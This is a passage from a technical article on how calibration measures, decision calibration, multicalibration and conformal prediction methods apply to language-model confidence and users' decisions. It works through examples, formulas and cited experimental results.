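CDL measures the loss to the worst-affected user, whose stakes may be quite different from those of the user being considered. If a model gave every answer 95% confidence and 80% were correct, its CDL would be 0.16. If it gave every answer 45% confidence and 60% were correct, its CDL would be 0.27, because someone with a threshold just above 45% would ignore answers well worth acting on. CDL is higher for the underconfident model, but in the +1/−9/0 case the overconfident model causes the greater loss. A developer who knows the stakes should calculate the loss at those stakes and use CDL only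 when they are unknown.

When a model uses many confidence levels, most predictions are too far from any one user's threshold for their errors to change that user's decision. Hu and Wu show this for predictions spread evenly over many levels. For example, with 10,000 predictions at 100 levels, each off by 10 points, the ECE is 0.1. Someone with a threshold of 50% can make a wrong choice only at the 20 or so levels within 10 points of it, so the loss is at most about 0.04. With a million predictions at 1,000 levels, each off by about 3 points, the ECE falls to 0.03 and the limit on the loss falls to 0.004.

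Some other measures have the opposite flaw and give a harmful model a nearly perfect score. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, all dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all wet. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated forecast of 50% every day, so a measure based on that distance is close to zero. Yet anyone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% carries it on every dry day and has none on every wet day. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts would make the umbrella choice close to a coin toss, as it would be with a constant 50%. Hartline and colleagues prove that the right noise turns a distance of $\varepsilon$ into an ECE and a CDL of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and that no method of this kind can do better in general.

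### Estimating the loss from a sample

A developer has only a finite set of graded answers. If every answer has a slightly different confidence, one right or wrong answer is the only evidence of whether a confidence of 87.3% was accurate, and that isn't enough to tell. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the squared version of expected calibration error (ECE). If the confidences cover some range around 50%, any method's average estimate will in some cases be wrong by at least about 0.125, however large the sample.

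Sorting answers into bins avoids this difficulty but can hide serious errors. Suppose one bin holds 50 answers with 95% confidence, of which 85% are correct, and 50 with 85% confidence, of which 95% are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the binned ECE is zero. In the +1/−9/0 case, the user acts on the answers with 95% confidence and loses 25 points, when acting on the other 50 would have gained 25.

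Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - c_i)(y_{i+1} - c_{i+1})$$

Neighbouring answers have almost the same confidence. If the model is calibrated, the positive and negative products of their errors cancel on average. If it is overconfident at that level, both errors tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. The expected product is zero only under perfect calibration and never exceeds the squared ECE. It can fall well below the squared ECE if accuracy jumps up and down between very similar confidence levels. With 10,000 answers, Chatterjee and Barber's test for perfect calibration, at the usual 5% level, detects a problem when the average product passes a threshold of at most about 0.01. A uniform 15-point error would give about 0.02.

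To be useful to a decision-maker, a measure of calibration error should be testable (a sample can estimate it) and actionable (a low value limits users' regret). *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure has both properties for users who act as if the exact confidence were the true probability. Its example is a calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every confidence in a sample is different, so someone looking back could replace each one with the actual result, 0 or 1. The regret calculated from the sample is therefore at least 1/9 for any sample size, even though the true regret is zero.

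One response is to limit which corrections count towards regret. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) introduces cutoff calibration error, which bounds what a user could gain from any correction that preserves the order of the confidences. Gopalan and colleagues show that testing against these corrections is generally feasible, whereas testing against every smooth correction would require an unlimited sample. They also study the familiar algorithm that merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequencies never fall as confidence rises. They prove that, given enough data, its result does about as well as the best order-preserving correction for every decision at once.

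But some errors reverse the order. In the bin of 95% and 85% answers, the best order-preserving correction assigns 90% to both groups. This raises the user's score from −25 to 0, while swapping the two labels would raise it to 25.

Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how the user responds. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), is a version of CDL that first rounds each confidence at random to a neighbouring point on a grid, with odds that preserve its average. The grid is finer when the loss is small. If users round in the same way before deciding, their swap regret is at most four times SCDL. But rounding can also lead to worse decisions. On a grid of eighths, 95% becomes 100% six times in ten and 87.5% otherwise, so a user in the +1/−9/0 case would abstain on 40% of the answers whose 95% confidence is sound.

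| Measure | What a low value guarantees | How the estimation error shrinks with $T$ answers |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Low regret for every user | It need not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Little to gain from order-preserving corrections | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Binned ECE | Low regret for users who round | $1/T^{1/3}$ |
| SCDL | Low regret for users who round | About $(\ln T)/\sqrt{T}$ for a calibrated model |

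The theoretical advantage of SCDL over binned ECE appears only in very large samples. If we ignore constants, the last two formulas give 0.010 and 0.014 for a million answers. In Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments, though, SCDL varied least between samples in most settings. It also still tracked swap regret when the best correction reversed the order, but cutoff calibration error did not.

Calibration is easier to test for a chatbot's stated confidence than the theory suggests. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* notes that expected calibration error is testable for models with a limited set of confidence values. Michael and colleagues found that chat models mostly state multiples of 5%. There are only 21 such values, so a few thousand graded answers can give a fair estimate of accuracy at each common one. Testing remains as hard as the theory suggests for token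 probabilities and classifier outputs, which can take any value.

### Calibration for a known set of decisions

If the developer knows what users will decide, full calibration asks for more than they need. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires accurate averages only within the cases that lead to the same action. In the stronger version that Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, use, the condition for a yes-or-no outcome is, for every action $a$,

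$$\mathbb{E}\left[y - c \mid a^*(c) = a\right] = 0$$

The average confidence must equal the share of correct answers, both among the answers a user acts on and among those the user ignores. This is enough to rule out swap regret. Within each group, the user's average estimate of every action's payoff is accurate. The user chose the action with the highest estimated payoff in each case, so that action also has the highest average payoff in the group.

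Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 91% confidence, of which 97% are correct, and another 50 with 99% confidence, of which 93% are correct. A user who gains 1 point for acting on a correct answer, loses 9 for acting on a wrong one and gets 0 for not acting has a confidence threshold of 90%, so they act on all 100. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the model is decision-calibrated for this user despite an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06. If the user loses 19 points for a mistake instead of 9, the threshold rises to 95%. The user then acts only on the 99%-confidence answers, which are less accurate, and loses 20 points, while acting on the other 50 would have gained 20.

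Decision calibration has fewer requirements than full calibration, and the difference is greatest when a prediction has many parts. If someone planning a project wants probabilities for ten separate outcomes, in steps of 10%, there are about 26 billion possible combinations. Full calibration requires predictions to be accurate on average for each combination the model uses, while decision calibration requires this only for each action of each kind of user. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the decision calibration error is $\varepsilon$, swap regret is at most $2L|A|\varepsilon$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ is how steeply payoffs change with the outcome. With two actions, $L = 1$ and an error of 0.01, swap regret is at most 0.04.

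These results assume that payoffs change in proportion to the predicted quantity. This always holds for yes-or-no outcomes, but not for a cautious person predicting an amount of money. Such a person would rather lose a certain $100 than face a 1% chance of losing $10,000, even though the expected loss is the same. Lu and colleagues handle such users by predicting additional quantities that can be used to approximate each user's expected loss. For general payoffs, the data required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, though more slowly for some standard economic models of preference.

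### Calibrated but uninformative

Swap regret compares the user's choices only with other ways of using the same confidence numbers, so it does not measure how much the user would have gained from better numbers. Tang, Fang and colleagues note that a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is fully calibrated.

For example, Flat is the invented model that gives every answer 60% confidence. In the +1/−9/0 case, its user scores 0 and Sharp's user scores 30, but neither user has any swap regret.

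Evaluations should report payoffs as well as calibration. Hu and Wu explain that every decision corresponds to a proper scoring rule, and vice versa. A proper score is therefore the payoff for some user who acts as if the model's stated confidence were correct, and it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. The Brier score is the payoff for one such user. When the penalty for an error is known, reporting the average score at that penalty is more direct.

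Omniprediction is a more ambitious standard that compares users' results with those of other decision rules. An omnipredictor must let every user in a chosen class do about as well as the best rule in a chosen collection. Suppose the collection includes a simple rule, "act on geography answers and ignore legal ones", that would earn 25 points. Flat is calibrated, but its user always abstains and so earns less than this rule. Lu and colleagues define an even stricter standard, decision swap regret, which allows a different comparison rule for each action the user took. Both standards depend on the collection of rules, so users can still miss a useful pattern that none of those rules captures.

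### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can build a good calibration record without understanding anything about the world. Their forecaster predicts a yes-or-no event each day, knowing only past forecasts and results, while an opponent who knows the forecasting method chooses what happens. The forecaster can still become calibrated in the long run.

The forecaster has to choose its forecast at random. If the method gave a definite number, the opponent could prevent rain whenever the forecast was above 50% and cause it otherwise, which would make the ECE at least 0.5. When the choice is random, the opponent knows the probability of each possible forecast but not which one will be drawn.

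In one method, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring forecast values whose past errors are in opposite directions. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, but on less than 61% of the days with a 61% forecast. The forecaster then picks one of the two values at random, with odds that make the expected effects on the two errors nearly cancel, whether or not it rains. Unless some value has no error, such a pair always exists, because it cannot rain on less than 0% or more than 100% of days.

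Hu and Wu cite a proof that no method can make ECE shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ against every opponent. Their own method makes CDL shrink at about $(\ln T)/\sqrt{T}$, which is close to the best possible rate. Users can therefore avoid regret sooner than the forecaster can achieve a low ECE.

The users' guarantee holds even here, since their swap regret approaches zero. But the forecaster never needs to look at the sky, so a good calibration record is poor evidence of skill. The result is a limited practical concern for language models, because the method requires the outcome after each forecast and a chatbot seldom receives feedback on whether its answer was right. It matters mainly for evaluation, where a claim that a model "knows what it knows" needs evidence of discrimination as well as calibration.

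### Averages and subgroups

Calibration is averaged over everyone who uses the model. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence, and 95 are correct. Of these, 80 answers are in English, with 79 correct, and 20 are in Welsh, with 16 correct. If acting on a correct answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 9, and ignoring an answer scores 0, then users who act on every answer gain 70 points in English and lose 20 in Welsh. The model is calibrated and its users as a whole have no swap regret, but the Welsh speakers would have done better to ignore it.

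In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group $G$ in a chosen collection:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p,\ x \in G) = p$$

The groups can overlap, so a question can belong to "Welsh", "medical" and "short" at once. A standard method finds a group and a confidence level with a large gap between confidence and accuracy, shifts the confidence for those cases, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score, so the process eventually stops. In this example, it would lower the confidence of the Welsh answers to 80%, and the user would abstain on them. Multicalibration also helps with uninformative confidence, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence is not multicalibrated if one group is easier than another. Multicalibration has become a main tool for building omnipredictors.

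This protection requires data for each group. With only 20 Welsh answers, the margin of error on their 80% accuracy is about 18 points either way. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) studies a stricter form, swap multicalibration, which counts the error of the worst group separately at each confidence level. In the worst case, the number of examples required grows at least in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^3$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the collection of groups and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. At that rate, halving the permitted error takes eight times as many examples. In the same worst cases, a single fixed predictor achieves ordinary multicalibration, so the stricter requirement accounts for much of the data needed.

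Calibration within groups also requires someone to choose the groups. A user in a group that nobody thought to include has no assurance that the probabilities are calibrated for that group. Dividing the groups more finely eventually leaves one user and one question in each, and a single outcome can't show whether the stated confidence was calibrated.

### Forecasters with interests of their own

The company that supplies a model may gain when people act on the model's answers, even if those people lose. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study how a forecaster with this incentive would choose its predictions if its ECE had to stay below some limit and users took the predictions at face value.

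Suppose a company earns a fee for each answer that users act on. It knows that 50 of its answers have a 95% chance of being correct and 50 have a 45% chance. The table shows three ways to present these answers to a user in the +1/−9/0 case.

| Confidence shown | ECE | Answers acted on | User's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 50, 45% on 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| About 90.5% on 55, 45% on 45 | 0 | 55 | 2.5 |
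| Just over 90% on 66, 45% on 34 | 0.05 | 66 | −47 |

In the second row, the company mixes five weak answers with the strong ones and reports the group's true average. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user's gain falls by nine tenths. In the third row, the company adds 16 weak answers and overstates the average, which is 83%. An ECE of only 0.05 is enough to turn the user's gain into a large loss.

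The example also shows that a perfectly calibrated model never leaves the user worse off on average than ignoring it would, because abstaining every time is one of the replacements that swap regret covers. The company can take most of the user's gain, but it cannot push the user's average score below zero without some miscalibration.

According to Feng and Tang, when the company's payoff depends only on the prediction and the user's response, its best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and remain calibrated in between. They point out that neural networks often show errors of this shape, and suggest interpreting the training loss function as the forecaster's payoff. However, such errors could have many other causes.

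Their analysis assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Tang, Fang and colleagues drop this assumption and require approximate decision calibration instead of a low ECE. Their algorithm learns from past data how to serve the sender's interests, and for a single user it does nearly as well as a fully informed sender limited to the same kinds of prediction. The sender's aims can be benign. In one of their examples, a power company forecasts strain on the grid to encourage people to save energy. Still, users have reason to ask who measured a model's calibration and what its average score is at their own error penalty. In the second row, that score would fall from 25 to 2.5, yet the model would still pass a calibration test.

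### When the output is free text

So far, we have assumed that a user's payoff depends only on the action and on whether the answer is correct. This assumption fails for many outputs of generative models. A summary can be accurate but omit the main point, and two medical answers that are equally likely to be wrong can differ greatly in how much harm an error would do. The model also makes part of the decision when it selects one text from a vast number of possible ones.

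The Bayes decision rule carries expected payoff over to this choice. Let $\omega$ be something uncertain that affects how good a text is, $p(\omega \mid x)$ its probability given the request $x$, and $u(y, \omega)$ the utility of text $y$. The rule chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{\omega} u(y, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid x)$$

Suppose an AI tutor is unsure whether a student needs a hint (60%) or an explanation (40%), and somebody has rated three possible replies.

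| Reply | Utility if a hint is right | Utility if an explanation is right | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hint | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| A hint and a short explanation | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| General encouragement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A tutor that acted on the student's more likely need would give the hint. A tutor that followed the Bayes rule would give the mixed reply, which is nearly as good as the hint if the student has that need and much better if not. A tutor that made the worst-case outcome as good as possible would give general encouragement.

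In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) tested both rules on mathematics tutoring. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 candidate replies, a smaller model estimated the probability of each teaching strategy, and a third model rated how well each reply suited each strategy. The worst-case rule considered only strategies in a set built to contain the right one 95% of the time. A separate reward model scored the chosen replies.

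| Method | Reward | Beat a plain sample | Beat the human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.858 | – | 71.6% |
| Bayes rule | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Worst-case rule | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

The worst-case rule failed for much the same reason as in the invented example. More than half the time, the sets contained two poor strategies (giving generic replies and telling the student the solution). These strategies had the lowest utility, so the rule picked replies that suited them.

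The other task was writing reviews of scientific papers, where the uncertain quantity was the score a reviewer would give. The Bayes rule improved every measured quality for all three open models tested. On one set of papers, it raised Mistral 3.2's rating for actionable advice from 1.92 to 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the worst-case rule raised it to 2.13. For Qwen3, the worst-case rule did best on several other qualities. As the number of candidates increased to 192, the Bayes rule kept improving, while the worst-case rule got worse.

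These experiments support the Bayes rule but don't show how much of the gain came from accounting for uncertainty. The rule picked the best of many candidates, and choosing the highest-rated reply without probabilities might have helped almost as much. The small model that predicted review scores was right only about 30% of the time. Daheim and Gurevych replaced it with one that used the human reviews and was right 59% of the time on one set of papers, but the quality of the chosen reviews hardly changed.

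The choice of utility can change which answer is best. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert a model's sampled texts into a simpler form, such as a set of answers, and calculate the best response in that form. If only one answer is allowed and every error is equally bad, the best choice is the most common answer. If the response is a set, and a missing item is as bad as a wrong one, it should include every item with a probability of at least 50%. Suppose a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and a third of its samples name only the Pacific, a third only the Atlantic and a third only the Indian Ocean. No ocean reaches 50%, so the best response is the empty set, a form of abstention that never appeared among the samples. If a missing item is three times as bad as a wrong one, the threshold falls to 25%,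 and the best response lists all three.

In tests with four open models, this method helped most where the responses had a structure it could use. On questions with several correct answers, Gemma 3 4B made 0.73 errors per question with it, counting missing and wrong items, compared with 0.89 for beam search, a standard way of finding a probable text. On trivia questions with a single answer, the method gave no consistent gain. The expected loss of the chosen response also indicated quality better than other uncertainty estimates in four of the five kinds of task. But like other methods based on sampling, the method misses an error that the model makes every time.

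Somebody must therefore define the utility, and the rule's guarantee applies only to the utility as defined. Daheim and Gurevych want practitioners to set their own criteria, and warn that a text chosen for one measure may do badly on another. Their own results may include an example, since the Bayes rule most improved how actionable the reviews' advice was, and they suspect this is because the rating model's instructions listed that quality first. No students or authors used the chosen texts, so the experiments measure only how well other models rated them.

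## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

A prediction set, like the one behind Daheim and Gurevych's worst-case rule, gives the user several candidate answers with one error rate for the whole set, instead of a single answer with its own confidence. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s. The error rate holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new cases resemble past ones.

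### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to ten skin diseases, and a clinic has 99 held-out patients with confirmed diagnoses. The clinic wants prediction sets that miss the true disease at most 10% of the time.

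1. Score how badly the model did on each held-out patient. A simple score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true disease, so a patient whose disease got 70% scores 0.30.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, score all ten diseases in the same way, and put every disease at or below the cut-off in the set.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every disease with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 80%, 12% and 8% gets a set of one disease, while a patient with 40%, 35%, 20% and 5% gets a set of three.

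With $n$ held-out cases, an error rate of $\alpha$ and a score $s(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to case $x$, the set is

$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\}, \qquad \hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest held-out score}$$

With 99 held-out cases, $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. With only eight, $9 \times 0.9 = 8.1$ rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set has to include every disease. A 10% error rate therefore requires at least nine held-out cases.

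### Why it works with any model

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true, for example, if all 100 patients are random draws from the same population. As Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, the score of the new patient's true disease is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the true disease is in the set. If no two scores are equal, the general result is

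$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(Y \in C(X)) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The argument uses only ranks, so it needs no assumption about how the data are distributed or how good the model is. A bad model just produces larger sets. If the scores were random numbers, each of the ten diseases would have a 90% chance of being in the set, and the average set would contain nine of them.

Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the truth. The promised 90% is an average over every group of held-out patients the clinic might have had, but the clinic has only one group, so its actual coverage may be higher or lower. The standard deviation of that coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 held-out patients and about 1 point with 999.

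A large prediction set can warn a user that a case is difficult. Chicago Booth Review's *Is ChatGPT Confident About Its Answer or Just Bluffing?* (2025) describes how Jungeum Kim, Sean O'Hagan and Veronika Ročková tested GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Their method groups similar questions and makes the sets larger in groups where the model did badly. For symptoms of psoriasis, a common skin disease, the sets contained 1.77 diagnoses on average. For pityriasis rubra pilaris, which is rarer and harder to recognise, they contained every disease on the list, which amounts to "I don't know". In another task, GPT-4o had to name a US legislator's state from their political ideology. In one example, grouping cut the set from 34 states to 19, which included the right one but was still too many to be much help.

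### Sampling until the set holds a good answer

A program can't score every possible sentence the way it can score ten diseases, so the program in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling. It draws answers one at a time and discards any that have too low an estimated quality or are too similar to an answer already in the set. It stops when the estimated confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

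If each sample independently had the same known chance $p$ of being acceptable, it would take $\lceil \ln \epsilon / \ln(1-p) \rceil$ samples to keep the error rate at or below $\epsilon$. With $p = 30\%$ and $\epsilon = 10\%$, that is seven samples. In practice $p$ is unknown and varies between questions, so the method uses held-out questions to choose thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping.

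Suppose one combination of thresholds fails to produce an acceptable answer for 10 of 200 held-out questions. If its true error rate were above 10%, there would be at most about a 1% chance of so few failures, which is good evidence that the true rate is no higher than 10%. The method corrects for having tried many combinations and chooses among those that pass. This guarantees, with 95% probability over the choice of held-out questions, that the sets fail on no more than 10% of new questions. If no combination passes, the method returns no sets.

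Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average error rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the answers' probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples. However, they evaluated only error rates achievable within 20 samples.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) describes a method that samples 50 answers per question, groups them by meaning and uses conformal prediction to choose which groups to include. The coverage target was kept at 90% on all questions, including those the models could not answer, and average coverage was only about 65%. The table shows some of the results.

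| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

In 16 of the 18 main combinations of model and question set, coverage exactly equalled the share of questions for which at least one sample matched the reference answer. With a fixed list of possible answers, conformal prediction can always reach its target by including them all. Here it can include only the 50 sampled answers, and the right one may not be among them. A larger model raised the share of questions with a matching sample only a little, from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B.

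One response is to limit the guarantee. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers one only for error rates above a minimum, to account for questions where no sample is correct. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would contain the answer. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it selected, still well short of 90%. Another response is to allow "I don't know" in the set. Azizi's detector for missing answers added it on 46% of questions, and 92% of the sets then contained either the right answer or a justified "I don't know". But "I don't know" was justified in only 57% of the sets that included it.

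### Deleting claims until the rest are probably right

People often want a single answer rather than a set. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, point out that a vague statement works like a set of more specific ones. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every statement that names a particular town or farm there, because it is true if any of them is. Making an answer less specific therefore has the same effect as enlarging a prediction set.

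In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into separate claims. A claim's main score was how many of five further answers also contained it. The filter deletes claims that score below a cut-off, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text. To set the cut-off, the method finds how strict the filter would have to be to remove every false claim from each held-out answer, then takes the quantile of these values as before. Suppose an answer has a true claim with a score of 5, a false one with 4 and a true one with 2. To remove the false claim, the filter has to delete every claim that scores 4 or less, including the true claim that scored 2.

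Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled the claims in 50 answers from each of three datasets. An answer counts as correct only if all its claims are correct.

| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics (MATH) | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

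In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, the filter removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the outline of his career. When the cut-off was set using only 25 held-out answers, the share of correct outputs varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct, because it contains no false claim. If a filter empties 50 of 100 answers, and 40 of the other 50 are fully correct, it meets a 90% target, but a non-empty answer has only an 80% chance of being fully correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filters on models that had reference documents to work from, and found that high targets often left outputs empty or with too little content to be useful. They recommend also reporting how many outputs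 keep at least one claim, and how many of those are correct. They also found that small models that check whether a document supports a claim scored claims as well as language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Deleting claims can also make reasoning hard to follow. If a filter removes the second line of a proof, the third may still be true, but the reader can no longer see why. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

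### Abstaining below a cut-off

The simplest adaptation keeps or withholds the whole answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), the model scores how similar its sampled answers are and abstains if their similarity falls below a threshold. Conformal methods set this threshold to keep the hallucination rate below a chosen limit, and the rate stayed below that limit in tests. The method abstained much less than methods based on token probabilities on a dataset with long answers, and did about as well as they did on trivia questions.

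A guaranteed error rate can be a share of all questions or only of the questions the model answers. Suppose a model abstains on 80 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 20 wrong. Its error rate is 10% of all questions but 50% of the answers it gives. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves the stronger guarantee, that accepted answers are correct with at least the chosen probability. But the proof assumes that the product of the method's scores is the true probability that an answer is correct, so the guarantee requires accurate probabilities, unlike that of ordinary conformal prediction.

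### Hard cases, changed cases and doubtful labels

Coverage of 90% can hide large differences between cases. If it is 95% on the easy four-fifths and 70% on the rest, then

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$$

and someone with a hard case faces three times the advertised error rate. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, though some applied papers describe conformal prediction as "personalized". Coverage within chosen groups is possible, but like multicalibration it takes more data. For factual claims and multiple-choice questions, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts to the difficulty of the prompt. It keeps the overall guarantee, and in its experiments coverage was more stable than with earlier methods.

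Coverage can fall when new cases differ from the held-out ones. In the same example, it falls to 82.5% if half of the new cases are hard, although the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues found failures of this kind when they set a filter's cut-off using claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by Qwen3-4B. The share of correct outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large in mathematics.

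They also replaced a tenth, a quarter or half of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further correctness fell below the filter's target. Putting enough false claims in the held-out answers brought correctness back up to the target but left many more outputs empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how common such errors would be.

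Some other methods give more weight to the most relevant held-out cases, which requires knowing how the cases have changed. Others adjust the cut-off after each miss, which requires someone to find out whether each answer was right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a harder version of the problem, in which feedback is limited and an adversary may influence it.

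The guarantee covers whatever the labels count as correct, even if the labels are wrong. Quach and colleagues counted a generated X-ray report as acceptable if a second model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to label claims and compared its labels with human ones. If a judge approves 90% of outputs but a tenth of those are wrong, only 81% of all outputs are both approved and correct. Human labels can also be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto did their own labelling because they had found extensive errors in crowdworkers' labels, and they counted subjective claims as correct.

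### Choosing by the worst case

Calibrated probabilities tell someone who wants the best average result which action to take. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that prediction sets can do the same for someone who wants a floor under their result. If $u(a, y)$ is the payoff of action $a$ when the truth is $y$, the rule is to choose the action with the best worst case in the set:

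$$a^*(C) = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{y \in C} u(a, y)$$

Their main example is chest X-rays, with these payoffs:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set is {normal, COVID-19}, the worst cases of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule chooses more tests. Someone who gave normal a 95% chance and COVID-19 a 5% chance would expect 9.5 from no action and 4.2 from tests, and would therefore choose no action.

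Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the set is all the doctor knows, and the error rate is below 50%, no other rule has a better guarantee across all the data distributions that fit the stated coverage. A second theorem concerns a doctor who knows everything about the data. This doctor chooses an action $a(x)$ and a floor $\nu(x)$ for each patient, and wants the highest average floor that the payoff falls below at most a share $\alpha$ of the time:

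$$\max_{a,\,\nu}\ \mathbb{E}[\nu(X)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left[u(a(X), Y) \ge \nu(X)\right] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A doctor who sees only a well-designed set can do equally well. For each patient, the set contains every condition under which the best action has a payoff of at least the floor. It therefore includes the patient's true condition whenever the best action's payoff reaches the floor, which happens at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. The best action's worst payoff over the set is also no lower than the floor, so a doctor who chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff is guaranteed at least the floor whenever the set contains the true condition. Ordinary conformal sets do not generally allow the doctor to do equally well, because they ignore the payoffs.

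In the X-ray experiment, a policy that used calibrated probabilities to maximise expected payoff took no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With prediction sets designed for these payoffs and an error rate of 2%, the worst-case rule cut that share to below 10% and lowered the average payoff by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations with an error rate of 5%, the same approach made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users disliked, but lowered the average payoff by 15%.

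The X-ray result partly reflects the payoffs, which Kiyani and colleagues drew up with the help of AI. An unnecessary test loses 6 points compared with no action, and failing to test a COVID-19 patient loses 8. If the patient is either normal or has COVID-19, testing has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43%. A hospital that considered this threshold too risky could increase the penalty for a missed case, which would make the policy based on expected payoff more cautious too.

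The worst-case rule also ignores outcomes outside the set. Suppose every answer from a model has a 90% chance of being right, and the permitted error rate is 10%. The set can then contain only "correct", so a user following the rule acts. The user still acts if the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 9 points to 99, although the expected score falls from 0 to −9. A user who fears rare disasters has to choose an error rate low enough to keep those disasters in the set.

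### No single best use

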